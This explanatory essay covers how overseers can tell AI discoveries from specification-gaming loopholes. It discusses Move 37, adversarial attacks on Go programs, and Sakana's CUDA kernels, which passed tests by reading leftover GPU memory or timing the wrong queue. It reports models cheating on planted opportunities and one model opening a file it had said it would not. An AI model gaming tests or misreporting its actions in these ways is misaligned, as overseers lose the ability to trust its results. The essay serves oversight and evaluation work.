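# How overseers should judge a novel but effective action an AI proposes

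## The overseer's decision: discovery or loophole

AI systems that learn by trial and error, or that search through very large numbers of candidate designs, sometimes propose actions that no person has tried, such as a move in a game, a computer program, a proof, or a setting for an industrial machine. Sometimes a proposal scores well on every available measure and nobody can say why. The overseer, meaning the person, team or system with authority to approve or refuse an AI's proposals, must still decide whether to go ahead. Either the AI has found something that people missed, or it has found a flaw in the way people measure success.

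A *novel action* is one with no close precedent, so past records and expert habit offer little guidance on how it will turn out. Its *specification* is the written goal, score, test or formal statement that defines success. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the specification without achieving what its author intended. When the specification is a training reward (the number that a learning system adjusts itself to increase), researchers usually call this *reward hacking*, though they use the term loosely. The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the term covers two things that can occur separately. Training may reinforce a habit that the developers did not want, and a finished model may cheat on a user's task, for instance by overwriting the tests that its code has to pass. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian,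 McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a definition that covers both, under which an action games its specification if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. An overseer rarely needs a finer distinction, because in both cases the high score is earned for the wrong reason.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. When they rewarded only finished stacks, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for steps along the way, including one for grasping the brick. While designing these rewards, they mistakenly based the grasping reward on the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification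 gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is easier to raise by turning the brick upside down than by lifting and placing it.

The other example is a boat-racing agent in the video game Coast Runners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI had assumed that points would track progress in the race. Its explanation, which applies far beyond games, is that people often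 cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use something they can measure easily.

Anyone watching either agent would see that it had failed, because people know what a stacked brick looks like. Judging an action is harder when the overseer has no such picture of success and knows the action only through its score.

### The spectrum claim

Krakovna and colleagues put desirable and undesirable surprises on one spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." They place the Lego flip at one end and Move 37, which startled Go experts in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, at the other.

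Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since anyone can tell a flipped brick from a stacked one. It makes more sense given that the 2020 post's spectrum measures how correct the specification is. An ingenious way of satisfying the specification is welcome if the specification captures what the designer wants, but if it leaves something out, the same ingenuity exploits the omission. Whether a surprising solution counts as a discovery therefore depends on whether the specification is correct, and an overseer could inspect the solution for a long time without learning that. The post states the claim in a sentence and does not argue for it at length, but the reasoning seems right.

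*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-authored, is a much longer collection of such cases, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. It reaches nearly the same view, that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole," and adds that human expertise remains vital for telling a breakthrough from an exploit. This goes slightly further than the 2020 view. Experts can often tell the difference after some work, even if there is no formula for doing so.

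### Why a high score cannot settle the matter

An action that works may still be a loophole, because "works" here means "satisfies the specification", and the specification itself is in doubt.

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that doctors use to interpret tests. The odds of disease after a test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. The same rule applies if the score is the test and soundness is the condition. A real discovery scores highly, and so does a successful exploit, by definition. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a high score barely changes the odds that the action is a discovery rather than a loophole.

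A high score is useful for ruling out plain failures. A still higher score may not help the overseer any further, as in the boat example, and it can count against a proposal if exploits reach scores that legitimate solutions seldom do.

Replacing the score with a human judge doesn't remove the problem, because the AI can exploit the limits of what the person sees. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold it. The specification had become what the person could see from one camera. The researchers fixed this fault by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In general, an overseer wants a *held-out test*, a check that the AI could neither see nor optimise against while producing its proposal. Sound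 actions should still pass a good held-out test, but there is no particular reason to expect an exploit fitted to the original measure to pass, so the likelihood ratio can be well away from 1.

If the score doesn't change the odds that an action is a discovery rather than a loophole, the odds beforehand matter a great deal. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few counts available. The researchers ran seven AI models on 36 long engineering and research tasks, three times each, and kept each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all. Most adapted or combined known techniques. Three used an approach that the researchers accepted as novel, and 16 exploited shortcuts specific to the evaluation. A solution picked at random from those 19 would have about a 16% chance of being a discovery. That figure is rough because an AI model did the initial sorting,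 the researchers rechecked by hand only the candidates for novelty, and a single model, GPT-5.5, produced half the shortcuts.

Originality is a weak guide to the value of an AI's proposal. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares AI agents with people who won medals in machine-learning competitions. Among the medallists, those with more novel solutions tended to win better medals. GPT-5 explored more novel solutions than the medallists did but gained no more from them. An overseer used to judging human work could easily give an AI's originality too much credit.

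Current AI systems also game specifications, as older game-playing agents did. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents assignments that called for honest work and planted an opportunity to cheat in each, such as a file holding the answer. Averaged over ten categories, cheating rates ran from about 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In four pairs of openly available models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training a model to reason by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) raised its rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. Both studies measure what models do when a loophole is available. Neither measures how often surprising proposals in ordinary use are loopholes, which will depend on the model and on how easily the task can be exploited.

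### Four responses

An overseer who doubts a proposal can do more than say yes or no. Four responses cover most of the ground.

The overseer can ask why the action works and withhold approval until someone can explain it. A good explanation can expose a loophole, and it can turn an odd result into knowledge that people can use elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues report that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments. He expected his equipment to produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement (a measure of how richly the states of separate particles are linked), but the program found ten. After several days of discussion with his adviser, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, and his group could then extend the idea by hand. This took expert time, and some proposals will take much longer than a few days to explain.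 An AI's own account may also be a poor guide to its conduct. In one run that Phan and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

The overseer can simulate the action by running it in a model of the world. This usually takes few resources and can expose bad consequences without anyone suffering them. Its weakness is the *simulation gap*, the difference between how an action performs in the model and in the world. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. Running that gait again in the same simulator would only have confirmed that it worked, so simulation helps most when the overseer's model differs from the one in which the AI found its answer.

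In a **bounded trial**, the overseer lets the AI take the action for real, with limits on its scale, duration and possible harm, and with a way to stop it. A trial can reveal facts that nobody thought to put into a score or a simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI trained to control a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. On the real device, the AI kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists in charge had thought impossible, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the researchers training the AI never to use it again. The researchers took those coils out of the AI's control and retrained it successfully. Trials take time and carry some real risk, and harm that builds up slowly may not show before the trial ends.

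Refusing the action requires no analysis and prevents any harm it would have done. But the overseer also loses any benefit it would have brought and doesn't learn whether it was sound.

### The approval threshold

Suppose for a moment that the overseer can only approve or refuse outright. Let *G* be the gain if the action is sound, *L* the loss if it is not, and *p* the probability that it is sound. Refusal leaves things as they are, so its value is zero. Approval has an expected value of

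*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero exactly when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If approving a sound action gains 10 and approving an unsound one loses 90, the overseer should approve only when the action is more than 90/(10 + 90) = 90% likely to be sound. Approval is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 on average when that likelihood is 95%, but 8 − 18 = −10 when it is 80%.

The rule balances two mistakes. Approving a bad action is a *false approval* and causes a loss of *L*, while refusing a good one is a *false refusal* and causes a loss of *G*. With the numbers above, one false approval does as much damage as nine false refusals. False refusals are harder to notice because nobody sees what the refused action would have achieved. Dharna and colleagues note that many top poker players had long ignored bets that were very large relative to the pot because they associated them with bad play. They took such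 bets seriously only after the program Libratus used them while beating leading professionals in 2017.

Medical decision theory uses the same threshold. Pauker and Kassirer proposed it almost fifty years ago for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though few doctors have adopted it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Substituting the gain *G* for *B* and the loss *L* for *H* gives *L*/(*G* + *L*). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease kills and delay is dangerous, but who will want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious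 spot on the lung.

Putting numbers on gains and losses is often the hard part. Nixon and colleagues partly avoid this by applying the rule in reverse. They start from the probability *p* that the proposal is a discovery, compute (1 − *p*)/*p*, and ask whether the gain is at least that many times the loss. For the 16% chance derived above, that ratio is a little over five. An overseer who cannot put a number on either outcome may still know whether the possible gain is more than five times the possible loss.

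The rule's conditions are hard to meet for novel actions. It requires a value for *p*, but by definition past records give no good value for a novel action. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 9,990, the threshold is 99.9%, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the soundness of an unprecedented action that precisely. Djulbegovic and colleagues also require the probability and the stakes to be independent of each other. An overseer who lowers *p* because a design looks alarming, then raises *L* for the same reason, counts the same worry twice. The tokamak controller also fits neither of the rule's two outcomes, because it did the job but strained the machine.

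The single threshold assumes that the overseer can get no further information, and this is the condition that matters most in practice. If the overseer can get more, two thresholds replace the single one. In *CATWAY* (2026), a decision method for robots that uses a language model's confidence, the robot executes an action above an upper probability, refuses below a lower one, and asks in between. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns software agents that act on stored information, has the agent run another check when the check is worth the resources it uses. It also sets a separate limit on the probability of serious harm, so a good average outcome is not enough to justify a dangerous action. Explanations, simulations and limited trials are all ways to get more information. In the example with a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and an 80% chance that the action is sound,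 outright approval loses 10 on average and refusal gains nothing, so a check that never erred would be worth up to 8.

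## Move 37: a Go move that experts took for a mistake

Move 37 is at the desirable end of Krakovna and colleagues' spectrum, but the experts who watched AlphaGo play it could not have placed it there. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games of the board game Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. The move came early in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Michael Redmond, who holds the highest professional rank and was explaining the game to English-speaking viewers, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, as if someone had told him the wrong position. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

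### Why it looked wrong

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In Seoul, White also received 7.5 points for moving second.

Players count lines from the nearest edge. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, while stones further in give *influence*, or help in later fights over the rest of the board. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* repeats a players' saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat.

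A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses the opponent towards the edge, where they usually gain some territory while the attacker gains influence. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, which puts the attacking stone on the fourth. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. By the usual standards this was too generous, because it invited Lee to take territory one line higher than normal in return for influence that nobody could measure.

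### How AlphaGo chose it

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. DeepMind strengthened the program before the Seoul match but kept the basic design, in which neural networks guide a search through possible sequences of moves.

The researchers trained one network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. The move it rated most probable matched the human player's move 57% of the time in positions outside its training data. The researchers then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. They used further self-play games to train a value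 network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

The search runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

Here *P* is the probability from the human-move network, *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move led to. Each evaluation combines the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game, and weighting the two equally worked best. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

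The term *u* steers the search towards moves that people would play. If one move has a *P* of 30% and another has a *P* of 1 in 10,000, the search must try the first move 2,999 times before its bonus falls to that of the untried second move. The search therefore explores unlikely moves less at first. But it could still override the human-move network, because *Q* doesn't depend on what people would do. If the first few simulations through an unlikely move turn out well, its high *Q* leads the search to run more of them.

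The fast playouts also imitate human play, so the high *Q* at Move 37 probably came from the value network, and hence from self-play. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) infers this from the published design. The essay adds that the search involves chance and that nothing in the design seems to guarantee that AlphaGo tries every legal move, so it could easily have played something else.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

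After the match, Google reported that Move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human." This figure is the *P* in the formula above, the human-move network's estimate of how often players like those in its training data, mostly strong amateurs on the internet, would choose that move in that position. It was not measured by counting human choices. People often misread it as the chance that the move would work or that AlphaGo would choose it. The network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, but that is weak evidence of how well it estimates the probability of very rare moves.

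The figure measures how unusual the move is and gives almost no information about its quality. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves. Many of them are pointless, and a network that predicts experts' moves well will also give tiny probabilities to the pointless ones.

How unlikely the move looks also depends on whose play the network has learned. KataGo, a later and stronger program that learned mainly from self-play, gives Move 37 a probability of about a quarter before it searches. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So the move was far outside the base distribution of human play (the range of actions people would take, with the probability of each) but well inside KataGo's.

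Move 37 was a very good move that people would not have considered, but it did not decide the game. Hassabis calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. However, stronger programs' estimates of who is winning barely change when AlphaGo plays it. These programs also rate some other moves about as highly, and they rate Lee's reply as a good one.

### Move 78 and the program's confidence

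Three days later, AlphaGo had already won the match and was ahead in the fourth game. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Google puts the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo answered badly. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's explanation on Twitter that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and then "dived on move 87." AlphaGo went on to make a run of poor moves and eventually resigned.

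AlphaGo's search formula also used the human-move network to anticipate the opponent, so AlphaGo would have spent little effort on a reply to which the network gave such a low probability. This is probably why it didn't foresee the dangerous move in game 4. The network had also given a low probability to a good move in game 2, but the value network's evaluation outweighed it.

Lee's move may not have been sound. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond had called the move brilliant but, after studying the game, was convinced that it "didn't actually work." According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have stayed comfortably ahead after it. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* argues that it was still Lee's best move and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong.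 These views are compatible, because Lee was losing and found a move that beat this particular opponent by exposing a flaw in its evaluation.

According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident from the midway point of game 2, which it won, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. In game 4, which it lost, AlphaGo estimated its chances of winning at about 70% just as it was going wrong. *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) reports that the estimate had also passed 70% by move 68 of game 5, which AlphaGo won. An overseer who saw only the moves and these estimates could not have used the estimates to tell game 4 from game 5. The one defeat does not show that the estimates were badly calibrated, and testing that would take many games, because even a well-calibrated program loses 30% of the positions it rates at 70%.

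How the moves looked was no better a guide. *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* describes commentators on game 4 wondering whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were errors or unusual strategies. Even after AlphaGo had won game 5, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that one early move had looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective.

Changes in the estimate were more informative than its level. At move 58 of game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, and Fan wondered whether it had blundered again. He checked the program's data and found that its estimate had barely moved, unlike in game 4. He still thought the exchange was foolish by the standards of a person looking for the best move, but AlphaGo had already accounted for what followed and was not behind. A sudden fall, by contrast, means that the game has departed from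 what the program predicted. But the estimate also stays steady when the program's calculations miss a problem, as they did between moves 79 and 87 of game 4. An overseer could therefore use a sudden fall as a signal to stop or take over, but should not approve a strange move merely because the estimate is steady.

### The four responses before the result

Suppose that DeepMind had needed an overseer's approval for Move 37 while the clock was running.

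An overseer who insisted on an explanation before allowing move 37 would in practice have had to reject it. AlphaGo would have produced a win estimate and an expected line of play, but no reason that a player could assess. The commentators couldn't give one either. Even now, the case for the move rests largely on a judgement that the resulting arrangement of stones will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, and such judgements are hard to put into words.

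Simulation looks much more promising, because a computer can represent the rules of Go exactly, so a simulated game can differ from the real one only in how the opponent plays. The overseer could have had AlphaGo play both sides from that position thousands of times, but both sides would have had the same blind spots, and a reply like Lee's move 78 might never have come up. A held-out test would have needed a different program of similar strength. No such program was known in 2016, since the version of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues describe had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. An overseer today could use KataGo for this test.

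The match was a bounded trial, since a bad move could at worst lose a game. But it was a poor trial of move 37, because the game lasted 211 moves and no one could tell from the result how much any one of them had contributed. AlphaGo's record over whole games was better evidence. By then it included wins over other programs, five straight wins against Fan Hui and a win in the first game against Lee.

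Refusing Move 37 would have meant choosing another move. The simplest form of the approval threshold assumes that refusal leaves things as they are, but a Go player cannot keep a position unchanged, since even passing gives the opponent a free move. The sensible comparison is between the chance of winning with the strange move and with the best alternative. Refusing Move 37 would have made little difference to the chance of winning, since later programs rate other moves as about equally good.

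A standing rule against moves that people would not play would have weakened play far more. The self-play network won 80% of its games against the network that imitates people, which gives a rough idea of how much, although not all of those wins came from moves that no person would try. A quantilizer, which samples from the better part of a base distribution, would seldom play such a move if that distribution came from human games. Researchers disagree about whether MONA, a restricted training method, could produce one.

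### Why trust was reasonable

The best reason to trust Move 37 was that people want a Go program to win, and the rules of Go define winning completely. In self-play training, AlphaGo received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. It had no way to earn reward without winning, unlike the boat in Coast Runners, which could score from targets without racing. If a move really improves the chance of winning, it is a good move however odd it looks.

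Go players often judge a position by how many points they are ahead, but a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 20. AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin, so in this respect it was closer to the real aim than expert habit was. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20, which is why some of its moves looked slack to commentators.

Even when a specification defines success exactly, an overseer must still judge whether a particular action will achieve it. At move 37 the result was still unknown. There was only the value network's prediction, and game 4 showed that such predictions could be badly wrong. But people can check predictions about Go by playing many games to the end, and nobody disputes who won, so AlphaGo's record deserved a lot of weight. An overseer in medicine or engineering would rarely have hundreds of comparable trials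 with such clear outcomes.

### Learning the strategies afterwards

Professionals soon began to copy AlphaGo. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo played a shortened form of a corner sequence described in textbooks as unsuitable for the opening, and at least one professional then tried it in an official game. DeepMind also reports that Kim Jiseok, a top Korean player, used another of AlphaGo's variations in a tournament and won.

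In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for such changes in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They judged each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves with no precedent in earlier games became more frequent and more closely associated with good decisions.

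This evidence is observational, so it cannot show that novelty caused the improvement. Part of the improvement could come from the fast, consistent feedback that programs give players on ordinary mistakes. Because a program did the grading, a player could also score well by memorising openings that programs rate highly, without understanding them.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. They worked with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that mastered chess by playing itself, without human games. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for the simplest vector *v*, meaning the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (‖*v*‖₁), that separated AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from inferior ones. They then kept a concept only if it contained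 information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if a second AI agent that lacked the concept could learn and use it.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve a set of chess positions built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and then tried a second set based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second set than in the first. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where they were already attacking. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero, which never acquired those habits, combines the same ideas more freely.

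The result is encouraging, but the study tested only four people and compared them only with their own earlier performance, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers scored them on agreement with AlphaZero and did not test whether they won more games. They also discarded the concepts that another AI could not learn, so the result may not hold for every strategy an AI finds. Still, the study shows that an AI can sometimes teach by example when it cannot explain itself in words. This would not have helped anyone deciding on Move 37 in the middle of a game, but it could help an overseer who expects many proposals from the same system.

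### Strange play that beats superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a much more reliable weakness in KataGo than the one behind Lee's win in game 4, which might have been a quirk of an early program. The researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games even when KataGo ran at superhuman strength. The attacker was not good at Go in general. Its most effective strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

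KataGo's developers and other researchers have tried to fix this weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were again versions of the ring.

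An impressive record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI will judge positions that those opponents never create. An overseer has more reason to trust an AI's evaluation of an action that is new only to people than of one that leads to situations unfamiliar to the AI. Move 37 was strange to people, but AlphaGo had plenty of practice in judging such positions from self-play. KataGo misjudged the ring, which was unfamiliar to it.

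### The divine move problem

AlphaGo also chose every later move on its side. A member of DeepMind's team sat opposite Lee and placed the stones, but he didn't choose where they went. If a person had taken over at move 39, the shoulder hit might have been a poor choice, because its value depended on using the resulting influence well for the rest of the game.

Hart's essay *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* builds a puzzle from this, in which a chess player may ask an AI for the best move once per game. At the critical moment, the AI proposes a move that makes no sense to the player. The player makes it anyway, cannot work out how to continue, and loses, because the move was best only for someone able to follow it up.

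Suppose that the AI's move wins 95% of the time if the AI also plays the rest of the game, but only 30% of the time if a person does. A plainer move wins 60% of the time when the person plays on. If the overseer is approving a single move and the person will play the rest, the plainer move is twice as likely to win. If the overseer is approving everything that follows, the AI's move is much better, but the overseer then has to trust all the AI's later choices, including its responses to unforeseen events. The 95% figure depends on the AI's later play, so it would be a mistake to use it as evidence for the move alone.

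Hart asks whether the AI should offer a move the player can understand or the player should let the AI play the rest of the game. He leans towards accepting that people will have to rely on decisions they cannot follow. One reader replied that failing to understand an AI's decisions matters much less than the danger that its goals are bad. That danger hardly arises in chess, because winning is clearly defined. In other settings, letting the AI make the later decisions exposes the overseer to flaws in its goals as well as in its judgement.

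An overseer has options between refusing and handing over everything. They can ask the AI for the action that works best given who will carry on afterwards, and can ask at each stage what would happen if a person had to take over. A plan that is excellent if completed but disastrous if abandoned halfway needs much stronger evidence than one that people can safely leave at any step.

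## GPU programs that seemed a hundred times faster

AlphaGo could earn its reward only by winning, so people had reason to doubt its judgement but not its goal. With AI-written software, the main doubt is whether the score can be trusted. Running a program shows within seconds whether it passes its tests and how long it takes. But the tests are programs too, and they have their own mistakes, which a search through thousands of candidates is very good at finding.

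### Sakana's announcement

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, and most AI models run on them. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most researchers never write kernels and instead describe the operation in PyTorch, a popular software library that supplies general-purpose ones. An expert can often write a faster kernel for a particular job using CUDA, a programming platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA, but such experts are scarce.

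In February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced a system to automate this work. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. Language models translate a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel, and a test script compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's and times the kernel. The system then shows the models up to five kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompts them to write better ones. Each round produces four new candidates. No person takes part in this loop, so the script's results alone determine which kernels the models go on to imitate.

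Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) mentions a speedup of about 57 times on one kind of matrix multiplication. The paper's median speedup was only 1.34 times across all 250 GPU programming tasks in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used. The advertised speedups came from a few kernels at the top of the ranking.

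### How a kernel could pass without doing the work

Users of the social network X soon began to run the kernels Sakana had published. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user tested a kernel Sakana had listed as 150 times faster and found it three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. He added that getting wildly different results from two benchmark runs "should make them stop and think."

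The bug came from reused GPU memory. The test script first ran the PyTorch version, which wrote the correct answer into a block of memory. When the script had finished with the block, it marked it as free without erasing it, which is normal because erasing takes time. The AI's kernel then allocated a block of the same size for its own answer, and this could be the same block, with PyTorch's answer still inside. A kernel that wrote nothing would then appear to have produced the correct answer in almost no time.

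Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compares this to a system marking its own homework. The language models need not have understood the trick, though. A kernel that failed to write its output because of an ordinary mistake would have received a very high score, and the system would then have shown it to the models as the best example so far.

Sakana had seen a similar problem before the announcement, when it threw out some early results because the system had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. The later discovery suggests that the company removed the cases it noticed without closing the loophole.

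The company apologised, tightened its test script and promised to revise the paper. It also admitted that the system could exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarises an interview in which Ha put the likely gains at 10% to 100%. In Sakana's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times, which is within Ha's range.

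In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) arrived at a lower figure for the original kernels. They took 57 problems for which Sakana's archive held at least one kernel marked correct. For each problem, a language model reviewed the kernels from fastest to slowest until it accepted one. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52, which had an average speedup of 1.13 times by Sakana's own timings. The 450 include every candidate for the five problems on which the model accepted nothing. The count is approximate because the model only read the kernels and never ran them.

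### Exploits in the test and flaws in the task

*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists four common exploits. One is the do-nothing kernel that takes its answer from memory. Another is a kernel that runs in one GPU queue while the script times a different queue, so the clock stops too early. In the other two, the program gives a correct answer without running a kernel the model wrote. Either the model calls a ready-made library routine, or it writes a CUDA kernel but never runs it.

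A library call may suit a user who only wants a fast program, but it is useless to someone measuring how well AI models write kernels. The other exploits are fairly simple to fix. The script can fill the output memory with nonsense before each test and wait for every queue to finish before stopping the timer. But the Stanford lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after each fix and are often harder to detect, so it advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel themselves. An AI that writes its own tests, as in one experiment with the MONA training method, can pass even more easily.

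Even a perfect test script would not fix flaws in the tasks themselves. One KernelBench task ends by averaging several values into a single number and applying softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the task's answer doesn't depend on the input data. A kernel in the follow-up study filled in this constant and scored a speedup of nearly 124 times. Its code still contains the long calculation the task seems to require, but the last lines ignore the result. More tests of the kernel's answers would not have exposed this shortcut, because the answers were right.

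The large gains on diagonal matrices have a different explanation. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal, so multiplying by it just scales each row of the other matrix. The PyTorch reference program carried out a full multiplication, zeros included. A kernel that skipped the zeros ran 51 times faster in the follow-up study, and Lange and colleagues present it as an example of cheating. That seems harsh, since the kernel computes what the task asks for and is faster than the reference. But any competent programmer could have gained most of that speed by rewriting the PyTorch version. The overseer needs to check what the new program is being compared with, as well as whether it is correct.

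### The physical-limit check

Some claimed speedups are greater than the hardware allows. A chip can perform only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so KernelBench's developers recommend working out the shortest possible time for an operation before believing a result.

Their example is the multiplication of two 4096-by-4096 matrices on an H100, an NVIDIA chip common in data centres. The answer has 4096 × 4096 entries, and each needs about 4096 multiplications and 4096 additions. The total is

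2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

At the number format in the example (two bytes per number), the H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second. The arithmetic therefore takes at least

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

The chip must also read both matrices and write the answer. That is 3 × 4096² numbers, or about 100 million bytes, and moving them at 3.35 trillion bytes per second takes about 0.03 milliseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the program must take at least as long as the longer of the two times. If someone reports 0.05 milliseconds, the overseer can tell that something is wrong without reading or running the code.

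The same calculation shows the largest possible speedup. If an existing program takes 0.2 milliseconds, no replacement can be more than about 1.45 times faster. Hari and colleagues estimated such limits for their 59 KernelBench problems, allowing for less precise arithmetic, and found that programs running at the limit would average about 7.5 times PyTorch's speed. Larger speedups are possible on individual problems, but anyone claiming a 100-fold gain should be able to show that the reference program was unusually inefficient.

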